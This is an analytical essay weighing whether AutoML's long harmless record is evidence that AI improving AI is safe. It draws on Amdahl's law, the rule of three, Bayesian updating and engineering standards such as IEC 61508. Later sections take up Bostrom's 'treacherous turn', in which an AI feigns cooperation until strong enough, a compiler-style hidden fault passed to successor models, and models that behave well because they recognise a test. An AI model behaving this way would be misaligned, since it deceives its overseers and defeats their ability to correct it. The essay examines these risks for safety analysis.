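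The third level is recursive self-improvement, which for Yampolskiy includes the ability to replace the software's whole approach several times. In 2015 he knew of no working example. He also wrote that a truly recursive system would, in theory, escape diminishing returns. That makes the definition less useful for anticipating danger, because nobody can tell whether returns will diminish until the process has run for some time.

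Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, offer a definition that researchers can test sooner. They review work on robots that learn from experience and observe that a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system without being recursive. Under their definition, recursion also requires that what the system keeps from earlier improvements makes its next revision better, and that the component making the revisions uses what it has gained to help produce its own next improvement.

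Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. An expert's correction can teach it the right movement, which improves what the robot does. If the robot keeps choosing the wrong kind of repair, the way it learns has to change, for instance which attempts it collects or how it judges them. Recursion would begin only if understanding why earlier repairs worked led to better changes in how the robot learns, and if the component making those changes also got better at improving itself. They found robot studies that achieve the earlier steps, but none that isolates a gain due to recursion. They propose a two-round experiment that could isolate one.

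Most AutoML clearly fails this test. A grid search carries nothing over from one problem to the next. Zoph and Le's controller comes closer, because its improvement with practice is arguably a version of the first link, but it lacks the second link.

Chen and colleagues classify systems partly by who checks the improvements. In the first of three arrangements, a person reviews each change. In the second, the computer generates the signal that guides improvement, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In the third, a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the work they surveyed uses the second arrangement.

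Ordinary AutoML does too, so this scale doesn't separate AutoML from most current research. The factory's search and a research-capable model can both run experiments all night and leave the results for a person to approve in the morning. They differ in what they could do during the night and how much of it the person could understand. Conitzer worries in particular that if people must approve each step but can no longer follow what is going on, they may approve it because the AI argues that it is safe.

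### Whether the explanation could excuse any safe record

Defenders of AutoML's record can object that critics came up with this explanation after the fact. Whenever a new system turns out to be harmless, critics can say that its scope was too narrow or its gains too small, and that the next one is the real worry, so they could explain away any number of safe years.

The critics' best answer is that people can check the properties before anything happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki) lists capability, autonomy, access to outside systems and persistence among the factors that determine how severe the risks from AI could be. It warns against treating such factors as a universal checklist, but an inspector could assess most of them in advance. When the engineer wrote the factory's search program, anyone could have seen that it had no access to outside systems and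 would stop after twenty runs. An inspector can check a research-capable model in the same way before it starts work, and may find that it does have such access or has no set stopping point.

Yudkowsky explained in 2008 why some self-improving programs level off, before Auto-WEKA, Zoph and Le's controller or AutoML-Zero existed. So, at least for those systems, critics did not invent the point about compounding after the fact. This is only modest evidence for the theory, because Hanson did not expect such programs to run away either.

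The answer works less well for compounding than for scope. An inspector can see whether a model can change the system that improves it, but EURISKO had that ability and stalled. People have to measure whether the returns are high enough for improvements to compound, and so far they have mostly found out by running the system.

Yudkowsky's threshold is also very imprecise. In 2013 he guessed that an intelligence explosion would take much more than an improved compiler or genetic algorithm, but significantly less than a machine equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in many copies. Almost any system that doesn't cause an explosion could be said to fall below that threshold. But he also wrote that each time a program exceeds earlier ones in intelligence or in the amount of searching it does, and no explosion follows, people have some reason to expect the same of the next.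 By that standard, critics are wrong to say that AutoML's record is no evidence about newer systems.

Yudkowsky asked each side to write down its assumptions about growth and state which of them history rules out. That is a good procedure, but it doesn't identify an observation that would refute his view. He also admitted that if a trustworthy-looking model predicted no explosion, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it. Conitzer says that people lack clear frameworks for thinking about where recursive self-improvement would lead, which makes it hard for anyone to name a decisive result. The experiment that Luo and colleagues propose is more useful, because the worry about compounding would weaken if improved improvers were repeatedly no better than the originals at producing the next improvement.

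Yudkowsky did make one testable prediction. According to a later summary on *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, his post of 1 December 2008 held that a process able to make significant progress on other processes should either flatline or "foom" (improve explosively) when people turn it on itself, and that progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely. A commenter on another of his posts, *What I Think, If Not Why*, objected that an AI could improve itself without setting off a cascade. Yudkowsky has since said he was surprised by how far simple systems improve with more computing power alone, before any recursive self-improvement begins.

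The two-property reply does not depend on this prediction. Someone can believe that AutoML was safe because it was narrow and its gains did not compound, and still expect its successors to improve gradually. But if models measurably improved their own successors for several years while progress stayed slow enough for people to follow, that would count heavily against Yudkowsky's view that the result is either a flatline or a foom.

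## The view that AI improves AI only gradually

Some writers expect AI to keep improving its successors at a pace people can follow, and they treat AutoML's record as evidence about that pace. They argue that AI has contributed to AI research for years and does a growing share of the work, but that friction in the rest of the process keeps progress gradual enough to manage. The record shows that AI already improves AI, and it gives some support to the claim that it does so gradually. It does not directly show that the process is safe, because gradual changes can also do harm.

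### A growing share of the work

Woodside (2022), in *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is already here" and objected to talk of preparing for the day it begins. One of the post's seven examples was neural architecture search. In the others, game-playing programs such as AlphaGo improved by playing against themselves, AI reduced the cost of cooling data centres, GitHub Copilot helped engineers write code, Google used reinforcement learning to optimize its AI chips, Nvidia's graphics processors ran neural networks that helped design more efficient processors, and other networks improved a popular compiler. *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023) had 39 entries by October 2023. In one of them, researchers used GPT-4, a general language model, to perform architecture search, which AutoML programs had previously done.

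Most of these cases fall short of recursion as Yudkowsky defined it. The graphics processors come closest, since better processors can run more of the networks that help design new ones, but the list doesn't measure how much each round of design adds to the next.

Woodside attributed the slow pace in 2022 to humans, who are slow and were needed to make all the examples work. But Woodside expected people to become less and less involved, perhaps in a way that would feel sudden, and warned that the start of exponential growth often feels underwhelming.

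In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described AI improvement as spread over many systems. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, building benchmarks and searching for architectures, and specialised tools can take them over one at a time. Drexler's examples included automated searches for hyperparameters, architectures and better training algorithms. He noted that people still had to define the search spaces, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

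However, Drexler expected feedback loops to tighten until AI advanced at a pace that, "while readily controlled, has no obvious limits". He thought people could keep control because software engineers can separate the system that develops a product from the product itself, and can test a fixed version before releasing it. He expected basic research to need little human intervention because its results do not directly affect the world, while applications would need close guidance. Unlike Woodside, who thought human involvement slowed progress, Drexler thought people could keep control without slowing it.

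In a later essay, AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler placed AutoML at the routine end of a range of research tools. He gave the example of gradients, which training uses to adjust a network's parameters. Researchers once derived them by hand for each family of models, and software that automated this opened the field to many more people. Drexler wrote that such gains accumulate gradually and compound. He argued that relaxing one bottleneck changes little but that breaking all of them would be a revolution.

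### Why progress might level off

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a more pessimistic case in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". As quoted by Crivello in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet held that self-improving systems meet bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions, so their progress tends to be linear or to follow a sigmoid curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. His main example was civilization, which has long used its inventions to make more inventions and, in his view, advances at a roughly linear pace.

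Chollet argued in AI Podcast's *François Chollet* that the enormous growth in the number of scientific papers is a poor measure of progress because it reflects the resources going into science. If each advance takes more researchers than the last, a civilization can keep putting its gains back into research without making faster progress. Crivello disagreed and argued that civilization's growth has already been exponential. The dispute depends partly on what to measure, because economic output can grow exponentially while major discoveries arrive at a steady rate.

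Chollet also argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that it therefore makes no sense to imagine a mind that improves itself without limit. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this average includes worlds without patterns, but the real world has many.

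Yudkowsky's example was Laplace's rule of succession, applied to coin flips. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of landing heads. It needs no prior information about the coin's bias and can adjust to any bias. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it puts the chance of heads at about two-thirds. A rule that always predicts 73% does well only on coins with about that bias. Laplace's rule is therefore more general in any world that contains biased coins, though neither rule can beat chance on a fair one.

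He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go far better than any human in three days, without studying human games. This is good evidence that a system can surpass human skill without first absorbing human culture, but weaker evidence against bottlenecks. A Go program can play huge numbers of games and learns immediately who won, while a training experiment on a large model can occupy expensive chips for weeks.

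The science-fiction author Ted Chiang reached a conclusion similar to Chollet's in a 2021 New Yorker article, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, says the article argues against the idea that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves. Chiang compared AI to a compiler, which can improve itself only up to a point. Like Chollet, he thought that recursive self-improvement happens in civilization as a whole. De Vries mostly accepts this claim in *Until Its Time Comes*.

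Chiang and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI will behave like a compiler, though they agree about how compilers behave. The comparison fits AutoML well but is less convincing for a model that can do research, because it can look for a different problem when the first one stops yielding gains.

### Amdahl's law

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives a more practical account of friction in *Lossy self-improvement*, an early 2026 essay in Interconnects. He recalls the "immense hype" around AutoML between 2017 and 2022 and writes that it "never translated into changing my job". This is one person's experience, but the essay also uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture that explains why good software could have had so little effect.

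Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and 20 of them go into tuning hyperparameters. A program that tunes ten times faster cuts those 20 days to two. The project now takes 82 days, so the research runs 1.22 times as fast. Even a program that tuned instantly would leave 80 days of other work, for a speedup of 1.25. In general, if s is the automated share of the work and k is how many times faster that share runs, then:

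speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

As k grows, s/k shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches a limit of 1/(1 − s).

| Share automated (s) | Speedup when k = 10 | Speedup when k = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The 20% figure for tuning is only an illustration, but AutoML always covered a limited part of research. People still chose the problem, collected the data, defined the search space and interpreted the results. AutoML could therefore have worked very well and still barely changed the pace of the field.

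Under the same formula, the limit doubles each time the unautomated share halves, so it is risky to predict the future from that small effect. Even thirty years of experience with low automation would be little guide to the effects of near-complete automation. Going from 20% to 30% automation raises the limit from 1.25 to 1.43, while going from 90% to 99% raises it from 10 to 100. One reader of Woodside's post imagined AI's share of the improvements rising from 60% to 90%, 98% and 99.5%. If those were shares of research time, the limits would be 2.5, 10, 50 and 200.

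### Lambert's three frictions

Lambert thinks AI development will not come close to full automation soon. In Lambert's view, a runaway loop rests on three assumptions: models can keep producing better models, each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop continues without losing efficiency. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but expects losses at every stage, and therefore expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

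The first source of loss is that AI can automate too narrow a range of research. Agents are good at lowering a single measure of error, but a lower error does not always make a model more useful. A leading model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. This narrowness keeps s below 1 in the formula.

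Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Agents built on the same model also tend to try similar ideas. Both problems limit how much faster the automated share can run. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that tools for coordinating agents can reduce this obstacle. Historically, such tools have developed quickly enough that a shortage of researchers was a tighter limit than coordination, but that could reverse if AI suddenly supplied huge numbers of researchers.

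Lambert's final friction is competition for resources within companies. Experiments on the largest models use enormous amounts of computing power, and executives decide who gets it. Lambert calls this a minor brake but expects it to last, because companies are unlikely to let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of computing power without supervision.

These frictions are plausible, but they depend on how capable models are and how companies use them, and both can change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI and that this is speeding up its work. It adds that fully autonomous development has not arrived and is not inevitable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the effective workforce of each leading lab will grow from thousands to hundreds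 of thousands as AI workers join it. Lambert objects that nobody could direct that many workers well, but human attention would no longer set the limit if AI could also direct them.

### How much automation a runaway requires

The fastest scenarios would require automating nearly all AI research. The 2025 forecast *AI 2027* estimates that an AI able to match a company's best programmer at any coding task, only faster and more cheaply, would make AI research progress five times as fast. The multiplier rises to 25 for an AI that likewise matches the best researcher, 250 for one vastly better than any researcher, and 2,000 for one much better than people at every cognitive task. By Amdahl's law, even if the automated work took no time, these speedups would require automating at least 80%, 96%, 99.6% and 99.95% of the work, respectively.

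*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that this leaves almost no room for tasks that are hard to automate. AI research includes cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, and some of these will be harder to automate than others. According to the essay, Amdahl's law often starts to matter in practice even at twofold speedups.

The forecast had already addressed this objection by arguing that AI can also choose better experiments. Suppose researchers spend half their time running experiments and AI can't speed that half up. If AI picks experiments that teach them three times as much, progress can still more than double. The objection misses this because Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of work, and better judgement can shorten the list. A contributor to Import AI makes a related point, suggesting that economists' "O-ring" model fits better. In that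 model, the value of each step depends on how well the others are done, so a single weak step can still spoil the result.

Readers of the essay also objected that each milestone assumes an AI that can do the hardest parts of the job. By definition, an AI that matches the best researcher at everything leaves no research task that is still hard to automate. The author conceded that the argument from Amdahl's law rested mostly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. However, *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* argues that the slowest step can still hold back a complex process. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how long it will take to automate the last few tasks. Even full automation would not guarantee runaway growth, since *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that the most extreme growth also requires the time for each cycle to shrink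 toward zero.

The essay on Amdahl's law also proposes measuring the share of AI research tasks that AI speeds up by factors of 1.1, 1.5 and 2. Large gains on a few tasks would suggest that bottlenecks still limit overall progress, while modest gains across a steadily widening range of tasks would suggest that the bottlenecks are easing. AutoML's record fits the first pattern, so it provides little evidence about whether current models fit the second.

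### Limits outside the laboratory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think most of the limits lie outside AI itself. They argue that AI affects society through a long chain of steps. Companies have to turn a new capability into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. An AI cannot shorten most of these steps by redesigning itself, so Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

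In his conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan used electricity as a precedent. Factory owners gained little when they replaced steam engines with electric generators. The large gains came from reorganising factories around the assembly line, which took 40 years. He also estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineers' work to begin with. By Amdahl's law, instant coding would make the whole job at most 1.5 times as fast.

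Narayanan said that a company might announce recursive self-improvement when its model had merely proposed many changes to a design, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked. He called that "glorified hyperparameter search" and said that AutoML had done it for a long time. At the other extreme, the model might have replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. He doubted that this would happen soon, because AI is better at tasks with checkable answers and nobody knows how to test creativity well. But he offered his explanations of AI's creative limits as hypotheses that still need testing.

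This is a useful warning about announcements, but the evidence from electricity is mostly about how quickly technology spreads through the economy. An AI company can adopt a better training method without retraining a country's workforce or changing laws. Its research could therefore speed up long before other industries caught up, although it would still need chips, data and time for experiments.

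Narayanan told O'Reilly in 2025 that recursive self-improvement would be no exception to the usual slow pattern and that safety does not require "extraordinary steps like pausing AI". But he and Kapoor admit in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan also defends their framework only "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. The framework is therefore a weak basis for rejecting a ban on recursive self-improvement, because it is least reliable in the case the ban is meant to prevent. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts that recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years.

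### Why gradual progress could still be dangerous

"Gradual" can mean smooth or slow. If automation made research ten times as fast, a company could do a decade's work in a year while each week's model was only slightly better than the last. Progress would be smooth, but regulators and safety researchers who worked at their old speed would have a tenth as long to respond to each advance. Drexler forecasts rapid improvement that is gradual only in the sense of being smooth.

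Narayanan and Kapoor treat safety and pace as separate questions. Their economic argument is that people adopt technology slowly, while their safety argument is that controlling AI does not seem particularly hard and does not require first giving it the right values. They write that someone can coherently accept either argument and reject the other. AutoML's small effect on the pace of research therefore does not support their safety argument.

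They also hold that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. That was true of the factory's photograph sorter, which could do no harm until someone installed it. It is less clearly true of a model that can do research and has access to outside systems, because it could cause damage while its developer was still testing it.

Even a process that levels off can pass a dangerous flaw from one version to the next. In *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, cowtrix accepts Chiang's comparison with compilers but points to a known attack in which someone tampers with a compiler so that it secretly adds malicious code to the programs it builds, including new versions of itself. An engineer who reads the new compiler's source code will find nothing wrong. The flaw can persist through any number of versions without making the compiler faster or more capable. Similarly,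 an AI that trains its successor could pass on a hidden fault even if the successor were no better at research.

The friction also may not last, because companies can use Amdahl's law to see where they would save the most time. If software does 99% of the research almost instantly, nearly all the remaining time goes into the 1% that people do. If half of that human work is checking results, a company could almost double its speed by dropping the checks. Competition would then push companies to cut the steps that let people notice a problem. Drexler answers that people can monitor research from outside the loop without slowing it down. If that works, the safety comes from the monitoring, which would have to keep up with the research however fast it runs.

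## What a record without accidents can prove

AutoML's defenders believe it has been used for thirty years without serious harm, though some critics dispute this. If the defenders are right, standard statistical methods for estimating the risk of an event that has never happened put a low upper bound on the risk from the next ordinary search. They give much weaker support to the claim that AI improving AI is safe in general.

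### Estimating a risk from zero accidents

Surgeons face this problem when nobody has yet died from a new operation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication absent from one series of patients can still occur in later patients. They recommended the rule of three. If none of n patients has had a complication, and n is more than 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n. After 100 operations without the complication, that limit is still about 3%.

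The rule of three estimates how large a risk could be before a clean record became implausible. If each trial independently has a probability p of disaster, the probability of n safe trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate of the risk instead of an upper limit. After n trials without a disaster, it estimates the probability of disaster on the next trial as 1/(n + 2). The rule assumes that before the first trial, every per-trial probability of disaster from 0 to 100% was equally likely.

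If 1,000,000 AutoML searches have all been harmless, the rule of three puts the risk of disaster at no more than about 3 in a million per search, and Laplace's rule puts it at 1 in 1,000,002. These figures look reassuring partly because a single search is such a small unit. A million searches in thirty years is about 33,000 a year, and at 3 in a million each, they would cause a disaster about once every ten years. Applying the rule of three to thirty harmless years gives the same limit, 3/30 or 10% a year. So if people keep searching at the same rate, we learn no more about the yearly risk by counting searches than by counting years.

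The inductive argument also depends on a third count, the number of times the practice has been extended, because its fourth premise is that a practice that has stayed harmless through many extensions will probably stay harmless through the next. AutoML had roughly five stages: tuning settings, choosing algorithms, designing networks, writing learning algorithms and configuring AutoML itself. The rule of three is inaccurate when each stage counts as one trial and there are so few, so the table uses the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

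| What counts as a trial | Safe trials (n) | Upper 95% limit for the next trial | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0001% |
| One year | 30 | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| One new stage | 5 | 45% | 14% |

The 14% is not a reliable forecast for the next stage, because the choice of five stages is rough and Laplace's starting assumption is very pessimistic for software. But the last row shows how little evidence there is about extensions, as opposed to repetitions.

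All of these estimates assume that the next trial is of the same kind as the past ones. If someone draws a million white balls from an urn, putting each one back, that urn can contain very few black balls, but the draws provide no information about a different urn. The estimates therefore apply to the factory's next grid search, which is much like the last million searches, but they may not apply to a model that writes its own code and runs its own experiments.

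The trials must also be independent, and AutoML searches often aren't. Many are runs of the same program on similar problems, with the same safeguards. If that program has a fault that appears only in untested conditions, more runs in the old conditions will not reveal it.

### Three explanations for thirty quiet years

Bayes' rule offers a way to see which beliefs the record should change. Take three hypotheses:

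- **A:** AI improving AI is safe at every level of ability.
- **B:** It is safe below some level of ability and dangerous above it, and AutoML has always been below that level.
- **C:** Any such activity carries a 10% chance of disaster each year.

Suppose someone starts by giving A and B a probability of 0.4 each and C a probability of 0.2. Thirty quiet years were certain under A and B, but their probability under C was 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of thirty quiet years under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

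| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Probability of thirty quiet years | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always safe | 0.4 | 1 | 0.495 |
| B: safe below a threshold | 0.4 | 1 | 0.495 |
| C: 10% risk every year | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The record nearly eliminates C, so anyone who claimed that all automated tuning was a serious gamble was almost certainly wrong. A defender is also right that A has become more probable, but B has too, by the same factor, so the odds between them are still even. Someone who started out thinking A seven times as likely as B would still think so.

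*The Problems of Philosophy* (Russell, 1912) describes a chicken in the same position. A man feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. After the chicken has been fed for 100 days, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 101/102 that it will be fed the next day. But "he will always feed me" and "he will feed me until I am fat enough to eat" both fit the 100 days perfectly. Knowing why people keep chickens would help the chicken choose between them, but more days of food can't.

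The chicken example is unfair to AutoML's defenders in one respect, because the chicken's days were all alike, while AutoML grew more capable. Each harmless stage ruled out the possibility that the danger began there. To see how much this helps A, we can set C aside, start A and B at 50% each, and assume there are ten levels of ability, with the danger under B equally likely to begin at any of them. If AutoML has passed through three levels without harm, B loses three-tenths of its probability and falls to 35%. Rescaling the two probabilities to total 100% raises A to 59%.

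So growth in stages gives A some support, but it has not made the next step any safer. The probability that the danger begins at the fourth level has risen from 5% to about 6%, because ruling out three possibilities makes each of the others more likely. These figures assume that B's probability is spread evenly over the ten levels. Someone who always expected the danger to begin near the ability of a skilled human researcher would have put little probability on the lower levels, so AutoML's progress through them should hardly change that person's mind.

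Distinguishing A from B requires observations that are more likely under one than the other. Developers could, for example, let a series of increasingly capable models improve other models on a sealed network, and record how often each one tried to get around its restrictions. The results would favour B if such attempts became more common or more sophisticated as ability rose, and A if they stayed rare. Critics attribute AutoML's safety to two limits, its narrow scope and the fact that its gains don't compound. Developers could test whether either limit matters by relaxing one while keeping the other.

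Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a scenario in which good behaviour misleads people. AI gradually takes over operating trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. It mostly works well, with occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgement, and smarter systems make fewer mistakes. People conclude from long experience that smarter AI is safer, which is true of weak systems. But an AI whose goals conflict with people's could have a reason to cooperate while it is weak and turn on them once it is strong enough to succeed. Bostrom calls this change a "treacherous turn".

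A grid search can't pretend to be harmless, so Bostrom's story casts no doubt on AutoML's safety record. It does complicate the tests that might separate hypothesis A from hypothesis B, because a model that behaves well because it recognises a test would pass whichever hypothesis was true. The story doesn't show how likely this is, but it gives developers a reason to study not only how often a model behaves well but also why.

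### A forum dispute over the same evidence

Readers of Woodside's 2022 post, *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*, had a similar dispute about the speed of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. One reader wrote that the post's examples were what you would expect if takeoff were gradual. Another, who said they about half believed in a fast takeoff, answered that you would expect the same examples if it were fast.

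A commenter used Bayes' rule to argue that self-improvement without a takeoff favours a slow model of AI progress over a fast one. The slow model predicts only steady growth, while the fast model also allows for a takeoff that has already happened, so the steady growth seen so far is less probable under the fast model. The commenter added that someone with a strong enough prior belief in the fast model could still prefer it.

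The half-believer replied that nobody on the fast side had expected such minor productivity gains to set off a takeoff by 2022. If so, the quiet years were almost as likely under the fast model as under the slow one, and they barely favour either. The reasoning from Bayes' rule is valid, but the size of the effect depends on how likely an early takeoff was under the fast model. Someone who began at 50:50 should move to about 53:47 in favour of the slow model if that probability was 10%, and hardly at all if it was close to zero.

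Another reply was that fast-takeoff models predict fewer AI-driven gains before the takeoff, so each such gain without a takeoff is some evidence against them. The half-believer doubted this because the two sides disagree about how sharply progress will accelerate, not about how much there will be beforehand. Even if the argument was right, the half-believer considered the evidence "pretty weak".

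Neither side could settle the matter with predictions made in advance. The half-believer recalled spending about an hour with Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, two researchers who expect a slower takeoff, trying to find something to bet on within five years. They had difficulty because they expected such similar things in those years. AutoML doesn't test Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI improving itself will either stall or improve explosively, because AutoML's programs were not working on themselves.

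### When engineers accept a clean record

Safety engineers have to decide when a component's history is good enough to trust it with people's lives. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. It lets engineers use a component that nobody has formally assessed under the standard if they can show it is "proven in use".

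The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements for proven-in-use claims "very demanding". The user needs records of the component's hours in service, software revisions and failures, with dangerous failures kept separate from safe ones, and evidence that the new application is clearly comparable to the old one.

In part 7 of the standard, IEC (2000) uses the rule of three to calculate how much failure-free history is enough. At the highest of four safety levels, a system that acts only on demand needs 300,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence. A system that runs continuously needs 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Engineers can reach such totals by combining the experience of many sites, but only if every site runs an identical version of the software on similar inputs and has an effective way to report failures. *Software Reliability and the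 Misuse of Statistics* points out that this part of the standard is guidance and isn't binding.

If each search counted as one demand, a million harmless searches would be more than three times the number the table requires at the highest level. That might support a claim about the next search with the same program on similar data, but it could not support one about a research-capable model, which is different software doing different work.

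IEC 61508 allows people to rely on the record under new conditions. Omron, which makes industrial control equipment, explains that if those conditions differ in any way from the old ones, they must use both analysis and tests to show that hidden design faults are still unlikely enough. This reverses the burden of proof in the inductive argument, because whoever wants to rely on the record has to show that the difference is harmless.

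IEC also doesn't count experience that never exercised the function in question. Its example is a routine that checks for hardware faults. If the hardware never fails, years of smooth running don't prove that the routine would detect a fault. Similarly, no grid search tries to evade its limits, so AutoML's years without accidents did not test anyone's ability to contain a system that does.

*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) uses an invented case to show how a small difference can make a good record misleading. A temperature sensor's software has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. By the rule of three, it should fail no more than about once in 19 years. The supplier then installs the same software with new supporting chips in a plant that regularly reaches extreme temperatures. The old plants reached them only occasionally and then shut down,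 which reset the software. In the new plant, the chips send several error signals at once, the memory for logging them overflows, and the sensor fails about every two weeks. Every condition was within its specification, and the assessor had judged the two uses "sufficiently similar".

Something like this happened with the European launcher Ariane 5, which used nearly the same navigation software as its predecessor, Ariane 4. According to the journalist Tim Furniss, the navigation unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches. Laplace's rule would have put the risk on the next such launch at 1 in 59.

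Ariane 5 accelerated faster than Ariane 4 and followed a different path. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) found that a number representing horizontal motion caused an error when the software converted it to another format. The computer and its backup ran identical software, and both were designed to shut down after any such error. The rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers had apparently kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

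Even when conditions stay the same, a clean record supports less confidence than people tend to expect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with no opinion about how often a program fails. If the program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the observer should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failing, which means an even chance of lasting as long again. Some aircraft systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. The observer would need to watch such a system run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to give it an even chance of running for another billion.

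After thirty harmless years of AutoML, the formula gives a 75% chance of ten more, and so a 25% chance of a first disaster within a decade. Hardly anyone thinks grid searches are that risky, because engineers know how they work and can see that they have no way to cause a disaster. Most of people's justified confidence in AutoML comes from this understanding, and the thirty years add relatively little. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion about critical software, where an observer can be sure of very high reliability only by starting with strong and well-founded beliefs. Anyone who wants to extend the confidence in AutoML to research-capable models would need a similar understanding of those models.

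Littlewood and Strigini also examine products that engineers improve in small steps, the nearest equivalent to AutoML's growth in stages. Confidence can build up if each change is small, each version runs long enough to have its own record, and engineers understand how the parts affect one another. Software often doesn't meet the last condition. In some large systems with a long history of repairs, the next repair was as likely to make the program less reliable as to make it more reliable.

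In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini still thought their basic message was valid, but denied that they had set a fixed limit on what anyone could show. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and what people already know about similar systems. Defenders of self-improvement can therefore collect better evidence about the new systems instead of relying on the old ones.

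### Which differences matter

Defenders can fairly reply that past cases always differ in some way from the cases they are used to predict. Tomorrow's AutoML search will use new data and perhaps a newer chip, and no two days at a chemical plant are identical. If any difference made past experience irrelevant, nobody could learn from experience. This is the best support for the defenders' demand that critics identify a difference that matters.

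The Ariane 5 failure illustrates a good answer. The rocket's new flight path mattered because it changed a number that the software had to convert, and the failed conversion shut down the computer. A new coat of paint would not have changed that number. The inquiry board concluded that a ground test with Ariane 5's expected flight data would have exposed the fault before launch.

Critics can't, however, quantify how different AutoML is from research-capable models. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software, even between two aircraft control programs. So neither defenders nor critics can calculate how much of AutoML's record applies to research-capable models.

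The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* quotes John Stuart Mill, who asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to establish a general rule, while in other cases a vast number of instances without exception proves very little. One careful measurement of the melting point of pure gold is enough for all pure gold, because chemists know that samples of an element behave alike. A million white swans are weaker evidence about the colour of all swans. Russell explains in the chapter *On Induction* that this inference was sound for a person who had seen only the swans, but someone who also knows how much colour varies within animal species has a reason to distrust it. Similarly, an explanation of why AutoML was harmless can weaken the inductive argument without showing that anyone was foolish to find it convincing.

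Mill's question also arises when people choose a reference class. A research-capable model that improves other models is software that tunes software, a class with a long history and few accidents. It is also a program that can run code on other computers, a class that includes plenty of malicious software. Laplace's rule gives a probability of an accident for any class with a count of trials and accidents, but it provides no basis for choosing the class.

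One reasonable way to choose which cases to group together is to ask what made the past ones turn out well and group those that share that cause. If AutoML was safe because of its narrow scope and one-off gains, a model without those limits belongs in a different class. Defenders could instead argue that AutoML was safe because people tested each result and decided whether to use it. If so, and if people still do this for models capable of research, those models belong in the same class as AutoML and much of its record applies to them.

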